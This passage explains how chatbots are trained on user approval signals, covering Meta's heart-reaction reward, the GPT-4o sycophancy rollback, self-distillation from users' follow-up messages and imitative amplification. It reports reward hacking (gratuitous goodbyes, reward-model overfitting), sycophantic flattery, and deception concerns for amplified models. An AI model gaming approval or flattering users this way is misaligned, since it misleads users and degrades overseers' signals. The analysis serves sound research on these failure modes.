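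P[Love] had two known faults. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes marked down refusals that were correct, since few people love a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering the data to fix the second fault, saw little improvement, and relied on other rewards to compensate. One reward model scored helpfulness and another safety, both trained on the judgments of expert annotators. In outline, training then maximised

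$$0.7\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{help}}\big[r_{\text{help}}(x,y)\big]+0.3\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)\big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{love}}\big[P(\text{Love}\mid x,y)\big],$$

with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each average covers the model's replies to a separate set of prompts, so the Love reward applies to ordinary user messages and the safety reward to messages that try to provoke harmful answers. The weight $w$ was 0 for a baseline model, 0.1 for a "moderate" one and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

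The model wrote four replies to each prompt and was trained on the one that scored highest. This is the same method as training on accepted support drafts, except that a reward model chooses the replies instead of staff. A run took 256 GPUs one to two days. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is less than $40,000, so computing cost is no obstacle for a company that already has heart reactions from its users.

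### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three models and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Model | Weight on Love | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

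*Results from Han and colleagues. The hearts are calculated from a baseline rate of about 0.1%. Helpfulness and safety come from offline tests.*

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate model (reported 95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 19%) and by 28% with the aggressive one (19% to 37%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one user may send dozens, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate model's gain could be due to chance.

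The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length.

The aggressive model also began to end conversations for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the model said goodbye and repeated it at every turn. It could even answer a greeting with a goodbye. Like Composer's clarifying questions, this hack was a behavior users welcome in the right place. Both models trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

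But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. A million replies from the aggressive model would contain about 21,000 more goodbyes than a million from the baseline. If each goodbye earned hearts at twice the average rate, the additional goodbyes would account for about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, and it is much harder to say whether that tone was a hack. Some people wanted a warmer chatbot, but others may have wanted a straight answer about their relationship and left a heart for a kind one.

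Helpfulness fell from 1.53 to 1.28, a drop of 16%, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Taken at face value, the 0.25 gap means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. A company short of users might accept that noticeable loss. Han and colleagues preferred the moderate setting, and wrote that friendliness hacks put a hard limit on how far they could push the Love reward. They suggest counting the Love score only when a reply is also very helpful.

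All three models had rewards based on annotators' preferences, so the test measures what users' approval adds to the approval of paid experts. It does not compare the models with a chatbot trained by imitation.

### Fifteen generations of AI characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from between the launch and April 2025. Meta compared each of the eight later versions with the one it would replace in a seven-day A/B test, and seven of them raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which is roughly how regularly people engage, and 19.4% in depth, which is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. Depth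 leaves out people who didn't engage, so a model could raise it by driving away casual users. A gain in depth is more convincing when breadth doesn't fall, as with version 14, which raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

Each version began with SFT, which gave it a sound baseline. A small round of direct preference optimisation fixed urgent safety and style problems. RL then trained the model to give replies that a reward model predicted people would find engaging. The reward model learned mainly from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies.

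The SFT stage combined imitation with selection by reward, so reward shaped the model before RL began. For many of the SFT examples, existing models wrote several replies to a real user's message, and Meta kept the reply with the highest reward if it passed a threshold. Human annotators also rewrote weak replies and those that broke a character's instructions. Violations of those instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which Nie and colleagues credit to the annotation process, including comparisons and labels as well as rewriting.

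No experiment in the paper compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, so the engagement gains cannot be credited to reward alone. The experiments that do isolate a change found the following:

| Change | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| RL on prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of older traffic | +1.6% | +10.6% |
| GRPO instead of online preference optimisation | +1.5% | not given |
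| Images when the user asks for them | +1.7% | not given |

*Effects on engagement in A/B tests by Nie and colleagues.*

A later version, in which characters also sent pictures without being asked, gained another 2.1% in breadth, along with other improvements. A rival could add pictures without training on anyone's reactions. The results with DAgger suggest that fresh prompts might also help an imitator, but Meta tested them only with RL.

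Version 12 failed with real users, as breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. It had also started to overuse emojis. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model had scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually wide margin, but on prompts from internal testers it did so 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

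Meta also decided against using users' reactions directly as a reward in RL. It had trained models to predict whether a user would leave a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. But users often ignore a clarifying question and approve the final answer, so a thumbs-up predictor favours long answers over useful questions. Approval also clusters at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. The models could even predict reactions accurately from the kind of conversation, such as a romantic role-play, rather than from the reply itself. Meta kept the two predictions as extra scores for ranking candidate replies before SFT. This is still reward-driven, but users' reactions influence training much less than in Han and colleagues' work.

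A week may also be too short to judge a chatbot. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that people change what they ask as they get used to a model, and that this is another way a model's score can rise. Suppose users approve of 60% of a chatbot's small talk and 20% of its factual answers, and divide their messages equally between the two. Overall approval is 40%. If they stop relying on it as much for facts, so that only a quarter of their messages are factual, approval rises to 50% although no reply has improved. Novelty can also raise approval of a new model without better replies. A short test can also underrate a better model, since users may need time to discover what it can do.

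### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with a much larger audience. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates ChatGPT's models with SFT on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then RL on a mixture of rewards. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April.

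The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

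Along with the thumbs ratings, the update's changes to how the model used memory and fresher data may have contributed to the sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

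Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report from interviews with employees that people in the test were also more likely to return each day. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and relied on the evaluation and A/B results. The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage, so it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. Such a test can confirm that training has made a model better at winning approval, but it can't show that the model has become too good at it.

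Complaints began at once. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback to the late March version that took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that chief executive Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

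OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let personality or honesty problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try new versions early. In its first account, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still called a useful signal.

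### Were the losses a deterrent?

The update lasted only a few days, and withdrawing it did OpenAI little harm beyond embarrassment. The wider use of user signals in GPT-4o may prove much more expensive. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarised a Wall Street Journal report of at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model. The Journal also linked at least seven suicides to long ChatGPT conversations, some involving other models. Those links do not establish that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, let alone that a single reward signal did.

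OpenAI still had strong reasons to keep using the signals. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman declared a "code red" in early December 2025, seven months after the rollback. In his memo, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of users' choices. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement in science or reasoning, but one person who worked on the model recalled a "wow" bump in daily users. They add that some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

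When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about the new model's colder tone that the company gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It has more than 900 million weekly users, so a change of 1% is about nine million people.

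On this evidence, the losses changed how OpenAI trained on approval but did not deter it from doing so. The company told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, and that it balances feedback with expert review. It says GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. It also retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from people who felt attached to it. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, so OpenAI risked little by disappointing them. A large court judgment might further change how companies weigh the risks of training on approval, especially smaller ones that could not absorb the loss.

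### Paying someone else to judge

In 2026 OpenAI was also paying people to read users' conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that reviewers see real ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal details, to help improve the company's models. The reviewers score ChatGPT's replies, including for sycophancy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. These scores come from the reviewers rather than from the users the model might be flattering.

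Independent verdicts are expensive. Some of this work pays more than $50 an hour, and at that rate a conversation that takes six minutes to read and score costs at least $5, while a thumbs-up is free. Independent verdicts can be unreliable too. International Business Times describes projects with more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom were removed for using AI to do the work. One contractor who had trained models for several companies admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose.

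In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than normal. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher, so replacing users' approval with a broader standard did not reliably solve the problem.

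Some people in these conversations had asked Claude to write messages to a partner or a date and sent them unedited. A few later regretted it and told Claude that the message "wasn't me". A thumbs-up would have counted in the draft's favour, but the regret appeared only in what the user wrote afterwards.

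## Learning from what users say next, without a score

A thumbs-down shows that a user was unhappy, but the user's next message often explains why. A customer who writes "I asked for a refund, not an exchange" has identified the mistake, although the log contains no rating and no better reply for the model to copy. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train directly on such messages through self-distillation. The method resembles the on-policy distillation of coding agents, except that the teacher is the student model itself, with the user's next message added to its input.

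### Rating an answer again with hindsight

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a cracked kettle, and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry about that. I have arranged your exchange." The customer objects. The training software gives the model the original request again, together with the objection and an instruction to use it as a guide. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software only measures how probable each token of the old answer is now, and compares this with its probability without the objection:

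$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the answer's $i$-th token without the objection, and $q_i$ is its probability with the objection. Training makes tokens with positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with negative $A_i$ less likely.

After the words "I have arranged your", the model might give "exchange" a probability of 60% and "refund" 30%. With the objection in its input, these become 5% and 90%. The word "exchange" then gets a value of $\log(0.05/0.6)\approx-2.5$, while "refund" would have got $\log(0.9/0.3)\approx+1.1$. The objection barely changes the probability of the apology, so the apology's tokens get values near zero. A thumbs-down would have penalized the apology as much as the mistake.

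The full objective compares the two versions over every possible next token, and training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big),$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to the answer $y$, $o$ is the user's follow-up, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer's tokens before the $i$-th. The bar means that each update treats the better-informed version as a fixed target. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a policy gradient with $A_i$ as the credit for each token gives the same update on average, and they train that way because it is simpler. If it works, the next customer who asks for a refund gets one without having to ask twice.

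When a follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, such as a question about 27 × 4, the two versions nearly agree and the model hardly changes. The values are occasionally slightly positive, as if the user had mildly approved of the answer.

### Results with real conversations

The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A curated subset, WildFeedback, keeps the roughly 3% of conversations that contain some sign of feedback. About 6,000 of its 20,000 conversations had no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations with around 50,000 follow-ups. For comparison, Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size.

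| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Self-distillation, curated | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Self-distillation, uncurated | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Self-distillation, curated | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| SFT on the curated logs | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

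*Scores in per cent from Kleine Buening and colleagues. "Untrained" means before this training. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, IFEval tests obedience to explicit instructions, the ArenaHard prompts cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.*

The gains are mostly small, and they are largest on benchmarks scored by a judge's preference. But two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Curation helped, but the method avoided serious damage without it.

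SFT did far worse, but its training data was poor. It trained the model to copy every answer in the logs, and those answers came from older models whose users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check, and it gives little evidence of how well SFT would work on replies that support staff have corrected.

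In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave SFT better targets by using the preferred answers from pairs they built from the logs. On MemoryBench, which tests whether a model learns from earlier feedback, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training, 48.6 after SFT and 49.6 after hindsight self-distillation. The larger Ministral3-14B scored 49.8, 49.3 and 48.7, respectively. Most of hindsight self-distillation's advantage over SFT had disappeared, and neither method helped much.

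One problem is that people's comments mix requirements that any good answer must meet, optional wishes, and remarks with nothing reliable to learn from. Li and colleagues separated these in real conversations and found that only 19% of the parts were requirements, while 43% were wishes. If one customer asks for an explanation with a cooking analogy, training on the whole message could make cooking analogies the default for everyone. Their system learns requirements and wishes separately, and it raised Qwen3-8B's score to 55.9.

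### A preference that reverses

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person, using simulated users. One user wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In another run, they reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon switched to the new style. A larger model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

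These users gave unusually clear feedback. They were played by another language model, which was told to comment only on the preference in question, and the judge was told to ignore factual accuracy. In Li and colleagues' data, simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. In some of the tests, putting the user's preferences in the original model's prompt worked about as well as training, so a company that only wants to remember one customer's preferences may not need to change any weights.

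### Adding a score to OpenClaw

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. A judge model reads what follows each of the assistant's actions, such as a user's reply or an error message. If that response contains a correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint, and the assistant learns to match, without the hint, what it would have written with it. The judge also scores every action as +1, 0 or −1, and ordinary RL trains the assistant on these scores.

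In the main test, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a style preference. Training counted as successful once the AI assistant's first reply satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Hints and scores | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
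| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Stored memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

*Averages from Wang and colleagues.*

Learning from hints alone was slowest, probably because many replies contain no usable correction, whereas the judge can score every turn. Adding a score makes learning nearly three times as fast, which gives a developer who starts with the score-free method an obvious reason to add one. But with one model per user, even the combined method barely beat stored memory.

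### Learning without forgetting

Self-distillation may also limit the damage that training on new material can do to a model's existing skills. The teacher is a version of the model itself, so its targets should stay close to what the model already does. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's demonstration instead of a user's reply. The student writes its own answer and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to it. Models trained this way were more accurate on new tasks than models trained with SFT, and they forgot much less.

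Comparisons of self-distillation with RL have produced conflicting results. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), self-distillation on coding problems balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did. But in *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and found that self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, because teacher and student amplified each other's errors. They conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and its token-by-token guidance is reliable. A support assistant that updates its own teacher every night from customers' complaints would have trouble meeting either condition.

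Self-distillation may also work less well for models that reason at length before answering. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning? (2026)* cites work in which it made such models worse, and several studies in which it mainly affected words that express uncertainty. A teacher that has seen the user's reply has less reason to express uncertainty, and the student may learn to sound equally confident without having seen that reply.

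### Imitation or reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their method to reward with a simplified model of the user. Let $r(x,y,o)$ be how much the user values the exchange when the follow-up is $o$, and suppose that

$$p(o\mid x,y)\propto p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}.$$

Suppose also that the language model takes in the follow-up as a perfect Bayesian reasoner would. It multiplies each answer's original probability by the chance that the answer would draw this follow-up, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Averaged over follow-ups, the credit for a whole answer is then

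$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average value of the answer to the user and $Z$ is a normalising term. On these assumptions, training implicitly pursues a reward that nobody has written down. The assumptions are unrealistic, and because $Z$ also depends on the answer, the best answer by this formula need not be the one the user values most.

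The method counts as reward-driven even without the proof, because the model writes the text and the user's reaction determines which parts become more likely, as with the accepted support drafts. This is true even though the developer collects no ratings and trains no reward model.

The pressure to please can therefore return. Suppose company policy allows only an exchange for the cracked kettle. If the model gives in to the same customer objection and offers a refund, training will teach it to offer one before anybody objects. A model that holds its position when it reads the objection would change little. The method could also make a model less flattering if its users complain about flattery. Wang and colleagues simulated a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written, and the assistant learned to provide it.

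Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups can reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt, which might help in the kettle example if the principles included the refund policy. The pressure is also shorter-term than that from a reward for retention, because the credit an answer gets depends only on the next message, not on whether the customer returns a week later.

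Shenfeld and colleagues' version can avoid the problem. If the teacher's extra text is a staff member's correction, and the company trains on all such corrections without selecting them by results, then self-distillation is a way of imitating people. A developer who rejects rewards could use it, and the model might forget less than with SFT.

### What the customer cannot see

Learning from replies can make a model more skilled than the user. A customer who cannot configure a router can still report that the connection has dropped again, and a model that is better at configuring routers may work out which of its instructions was wrong. The demonstrator ceiling doesn't apply, because the customer isn't demonstrating the task. The model is instead limited by what users notice and by its existing ability to correct a mistake once a user reports the problem.

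The first limit can be severe. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, fine-tuned small models every night on attempts that a separate model had judged successful from the user's reaction. The same limit applies here, although the method was filtering rather than self-distillation. On a customer-service benchmark where simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The judge had read the reactions correctly, but the customers didn't know that anything was wrong.

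A follow-up can also contain facts that were not available to the model when it responded. If a customer replies that the parcel should go to a new address, the teacher will favour that address, and the student could learn to state details that it cannot infer from its input.

### A product with reviewed hindsight

No developer appears to have reported training a released product on users' raw replies in this way. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with self-distillation but constructed a hint for each mistake it wanted to discourage. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case, a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan.

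Keeta first trained a model with 31 billion weights to imitate logs from its existing service, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An outside AI model then continuously inspected the new agent's conversations for mistakes. Low customer satisfaction could make a conversation suspicious but didn't establish that the agent had made a mistake. For each confirmed mistake, the outside model wrote a small repair to the first wrong decision, using only what the agent could have known at the time, and a separate check had to approve it. A teacher model received the diagnosis and the repair. The agent then made a new attempt and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to it. This is closer to learning from another AI's corrections than to learning from a reward.

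After five rounds, the agent's rate of confirmed mistakes in simulated conversations had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, below the 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it first copied. It still handled fewer simulated cases correctly than GPT-5.4, at 94.1% compared with 96.8%. Its customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 above, though that lead could be due to chance. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

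In the last round, Keeta also tried other training methods on the same 280 repairs. SFT made the agent call tools without stopping. Direct preference optimisation taught it to hand customers to a human immediately, and it got 15.1% of cases right. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of repairs, since SFT had worked well on a set about fifty times larger. Self-distillation may therefore matter most to a company that wants to update often from a few good corrections, though Keeta still relied on a stronger outside model to write the repairs.

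## Imitative amplification: copying a human who is helped by the model

Keeta could get its repairs from a stronger outside model, but a developer that already has the strongest model cannot. Imitative amplification is a proposal for how such a developer could build a better teacher by combining its current model with a person. The person answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to copy those answers without anyone scoring them, and the improved model helps the person with the next batch.

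### The loop and its limit

Hubinger defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The human can split the question up, put the parts to M and decide what to make of the replies, but the final answer is the human's. Training then looks for a new model that gives this answer directly:

$$M_{t+1}=\arg\min_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathrm{Amp}(M_t)(Q)}\big[-\log M(A\mid Q)\big],$$

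where $Q$ is a question, $A$ is the helped person's answer and $t$ counts the rounds. This is the SFT objective with a helped person in place of an unaided one. As the assistant improves, so should the person's answers, and the demonstrator ceiling rises with them.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested an early version on puzzles. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to say where an item ends up after a given number of shuffles. A short program took the human's place. To answer for 16 shuffles, it asked the model where the item would be after 8, then asked where an item in that position would be after 8 more. Once the model had learned to answer for 16 shuffles in one step, the program could use it to answer for 32, so nobody had to give the model correct answers to the longer questions.

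Each round adds only one level of splitting, but the levels accumulate because the person consults a model that copies a person who consulted an earlier model. If the copying were perfect and the rounds never stopped, the model would behave like an endless tree of humans consulting one another. Christiano named this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". According to Hubinger, reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is a way to reason about where the loop is heading. A tree with ten levels, in which each person works for a day and consults ten others, would contain more than a billion days of work. Christiano once guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity.

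### Why the training is short-sighted

Suppose a support model tells a customer that a refund is on its way when nobody has issued one, and the customer is satisfied. A reward for customer satisfaction would reinforce the false claim. In imitative amplification, the training software instead compares the model's probabilities with the reply that a staff member wrote to the same message with the model's help. If the staff member didn't promise a refund, a model that gives more probability to promising one has a higher loss, however the customer would have reacted. The training is myopic in the sense that the software can calculate this loss without sending the model's reply to anyone.

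The model's answers can still indirectly affect its later losses, because its help affects what the person writes, and that text becomes the next target. Hubinger points out that a model that aimed to reduce those losses might give simpler and less useful help, to make the person easier to predict. Training does not reward this, since each update treats the person's answer as fixed, but a model could acquire this aim in some other way. Hubinger therefore combines the loop with regular inspections, in which a person helped by an earlier version of the model looks for deception in the new one. He hopes it will be easier to check that a model is myopic than to detect deception directly. A myopic model chooses answers by their closeness to HCH, regardless of their consequences.

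The people being copied are not myopic themselves. A staff member, for example, words a reply partly to prevent a second complaint. A model that predicts what this person would write and a model that has acquired the goal of reducing complaints could produce almost identical replies during training, so the loss does little to favour the first. The method does remove any extra credit for manipulation that the person, even with the model's help, would not have attempted.

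### A support team running the loop

In a product, the loop could look much like ordinary customer support. A customer writes that the company has charged them twice. A staff member asks the current model to list the charges on the account, find the relevant refund rule and check a draft reply for promises the company cannot keep, then writes the final version. The company trains the next model on all such replies, without selecting those that satisfied customers. That model should be able to directly write replies that previously took a person and several queries.

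Suppose unaided staff make a mistake in 20% of replies, and so does the first model, which copies them. Each round of help then removes a quarter of the mistakes that help can reach. If $f$ is the error rate on work that help cannot improve, the error rate after $n$ rounds is

$$e_n=f+(20\%-f)\times 0.75^{\,n}.$$

The table's second row assumes that 12 of the original 20 points lie in tasks that nobody can split up, such as sensing whether an angry customer wants an apology or money. The third row returns to $f=0$ but assumes that each new model is slightly worse than its teacher, which adds 2 points per round.

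| Assumption | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help can reach every mistake | 20% | 15% | 11.3% | 8.4% | 0% |
| 12 points lie in tasks that cannot be split | 20% | 18% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 12% |
| Copying adds 2 points per round | 20% | 17% | 14.8% | 13.1% | 8% |

*Share of replies with a mistake, in an invented example.*

If a rival's reward-trained assistant makes mistakes in 10% of replies, the company's assistant overtakes it in the third round under the first assumption, never under the second, and in the seventh round under the third. If copying added 5 percentage points of error each round, the loop would not bring the error rate below 20%.

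In the puzzles, Christiano and colleagues found that the trained model was always less accurate than the helped program it imitated. Splitting a question into parts also increases the chance of a mistake. If a model is right 95% of the time about 8 shuffles, it will answer two such questions in a row correctly only about 90% of the time.

### Two conditions for competing

Hubinger thinks the method could be competitive to train if imitation can learn from few enough examples. He expects imitating human language, including embedded images and video, to be competitive for mainly intellectual work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If he is right, the method suits writing support replies and software better than folding shirts. Small coding agents have improved quickly through imitation, which is consistent with his view, though they imitated a larger model. He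 adds that the method would also fail if the models were too opaque to pass their inspections.

Performance competitiveness depends on whether HCH can solve the hard problems that people want advanced AI to solve. Hubinger expects the method to compete as long as a person can always break a task they cannot do into easier ones. Only the trained people who would supply the data need to be able to do this, so a company could choose its best staff and teach them to divide up their work.

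*Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) set a stricter standard for overhead and offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's broader approach was doomed. He wanted the extra resources it needed to become negligible, relative to those used by an unsafe system, as AI grew more complex. A constant overhead, even one that doubled the resources required, would make him pessimistic. In the puzzles, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning, which would be an overhead of about that size if it persisted in larger systems.

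### Tasks that need a flash of insight

People sometimes find a solution after months of thought without knowing how they found it. Wei Dai, one of the prize's commenters, argued that people cannot delegate the steps of a process they cannot observe. A model trained by RL might develop its own way of having such insights, in which case a loop built on explicit steps would fall behind.

Christiano answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level. It cannot search every possible continuation of a game, so it searches a few, trains a network to predict the search's result, and uses that network to guide the next search. Each round in effect looks further ahead. The network learns to recognise good moves that nobody could explain step by step. Christiano inferred that if RL can learn to be creative, amplification from a small core can too.

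Wei Dai was not convinced that this would carry over, because a person cannot extract a shortcut the model has learned and reuse it on a bigger problem. William Saunders, another commenter, suggested asking the model how likely a partial solution is to lead to a complete one. The person can then explore the most promising partial solutions first, even if neither the person nor the model can explain why those are promising. Saunders was not sure this would work for every kind of shortcut.

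The AlphaZero reply also has a drawback. The rules of a board game determine who has won, but a support team has only its own judgement of which answer is best. If a person helped by the model searches through thousands of candidate answers for the one that looks best, they may well pick one that looks good only because of a flaw in their judgement. Christiano accepts that the hard part is searching without introducing harmful optimisation. A loop that relies on such searches would lose some of the safety that made imitation attractive.

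### Experiments on splitting up work

The 2018 puzzles show how little human work might be needed. The program that split the questions needed to demonstrate its method only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. A second model learned to imitate the program's way of splitting questions and combining answers, then took over most of its work. A company could reduce its need for staff time in the same way. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments could not show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and expected feedback from actual people only in later versions.

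Ought, a research organisation, tried splitting problems among people that autumn. *Solving math problems by relay* (2020) describes the experiment, in which each participant spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed their notes and code to someone new to the problem. The groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone. One participant recalled documents so long that reading them took the full ten minutes. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers concluded little about splitting in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. A relay is also a harsh test, since the players pass work along a line and nobody keeps an overview.

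In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that ordinary companies already provide the evidence. In his experience, a product designer who can program makes a much better product than a designer working with an engineer, because so much is lost in communication between the two. Wei Dai replied that employees have conflicting interests and coordinators are expensive, whereas copies of one person would share a goal and cost little. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. The exchange doesn't settle how much cheap labour can compensate for poor communication, but Hubinger's "always" seems demanding, since a single part that can't be split can hold up a whole task.

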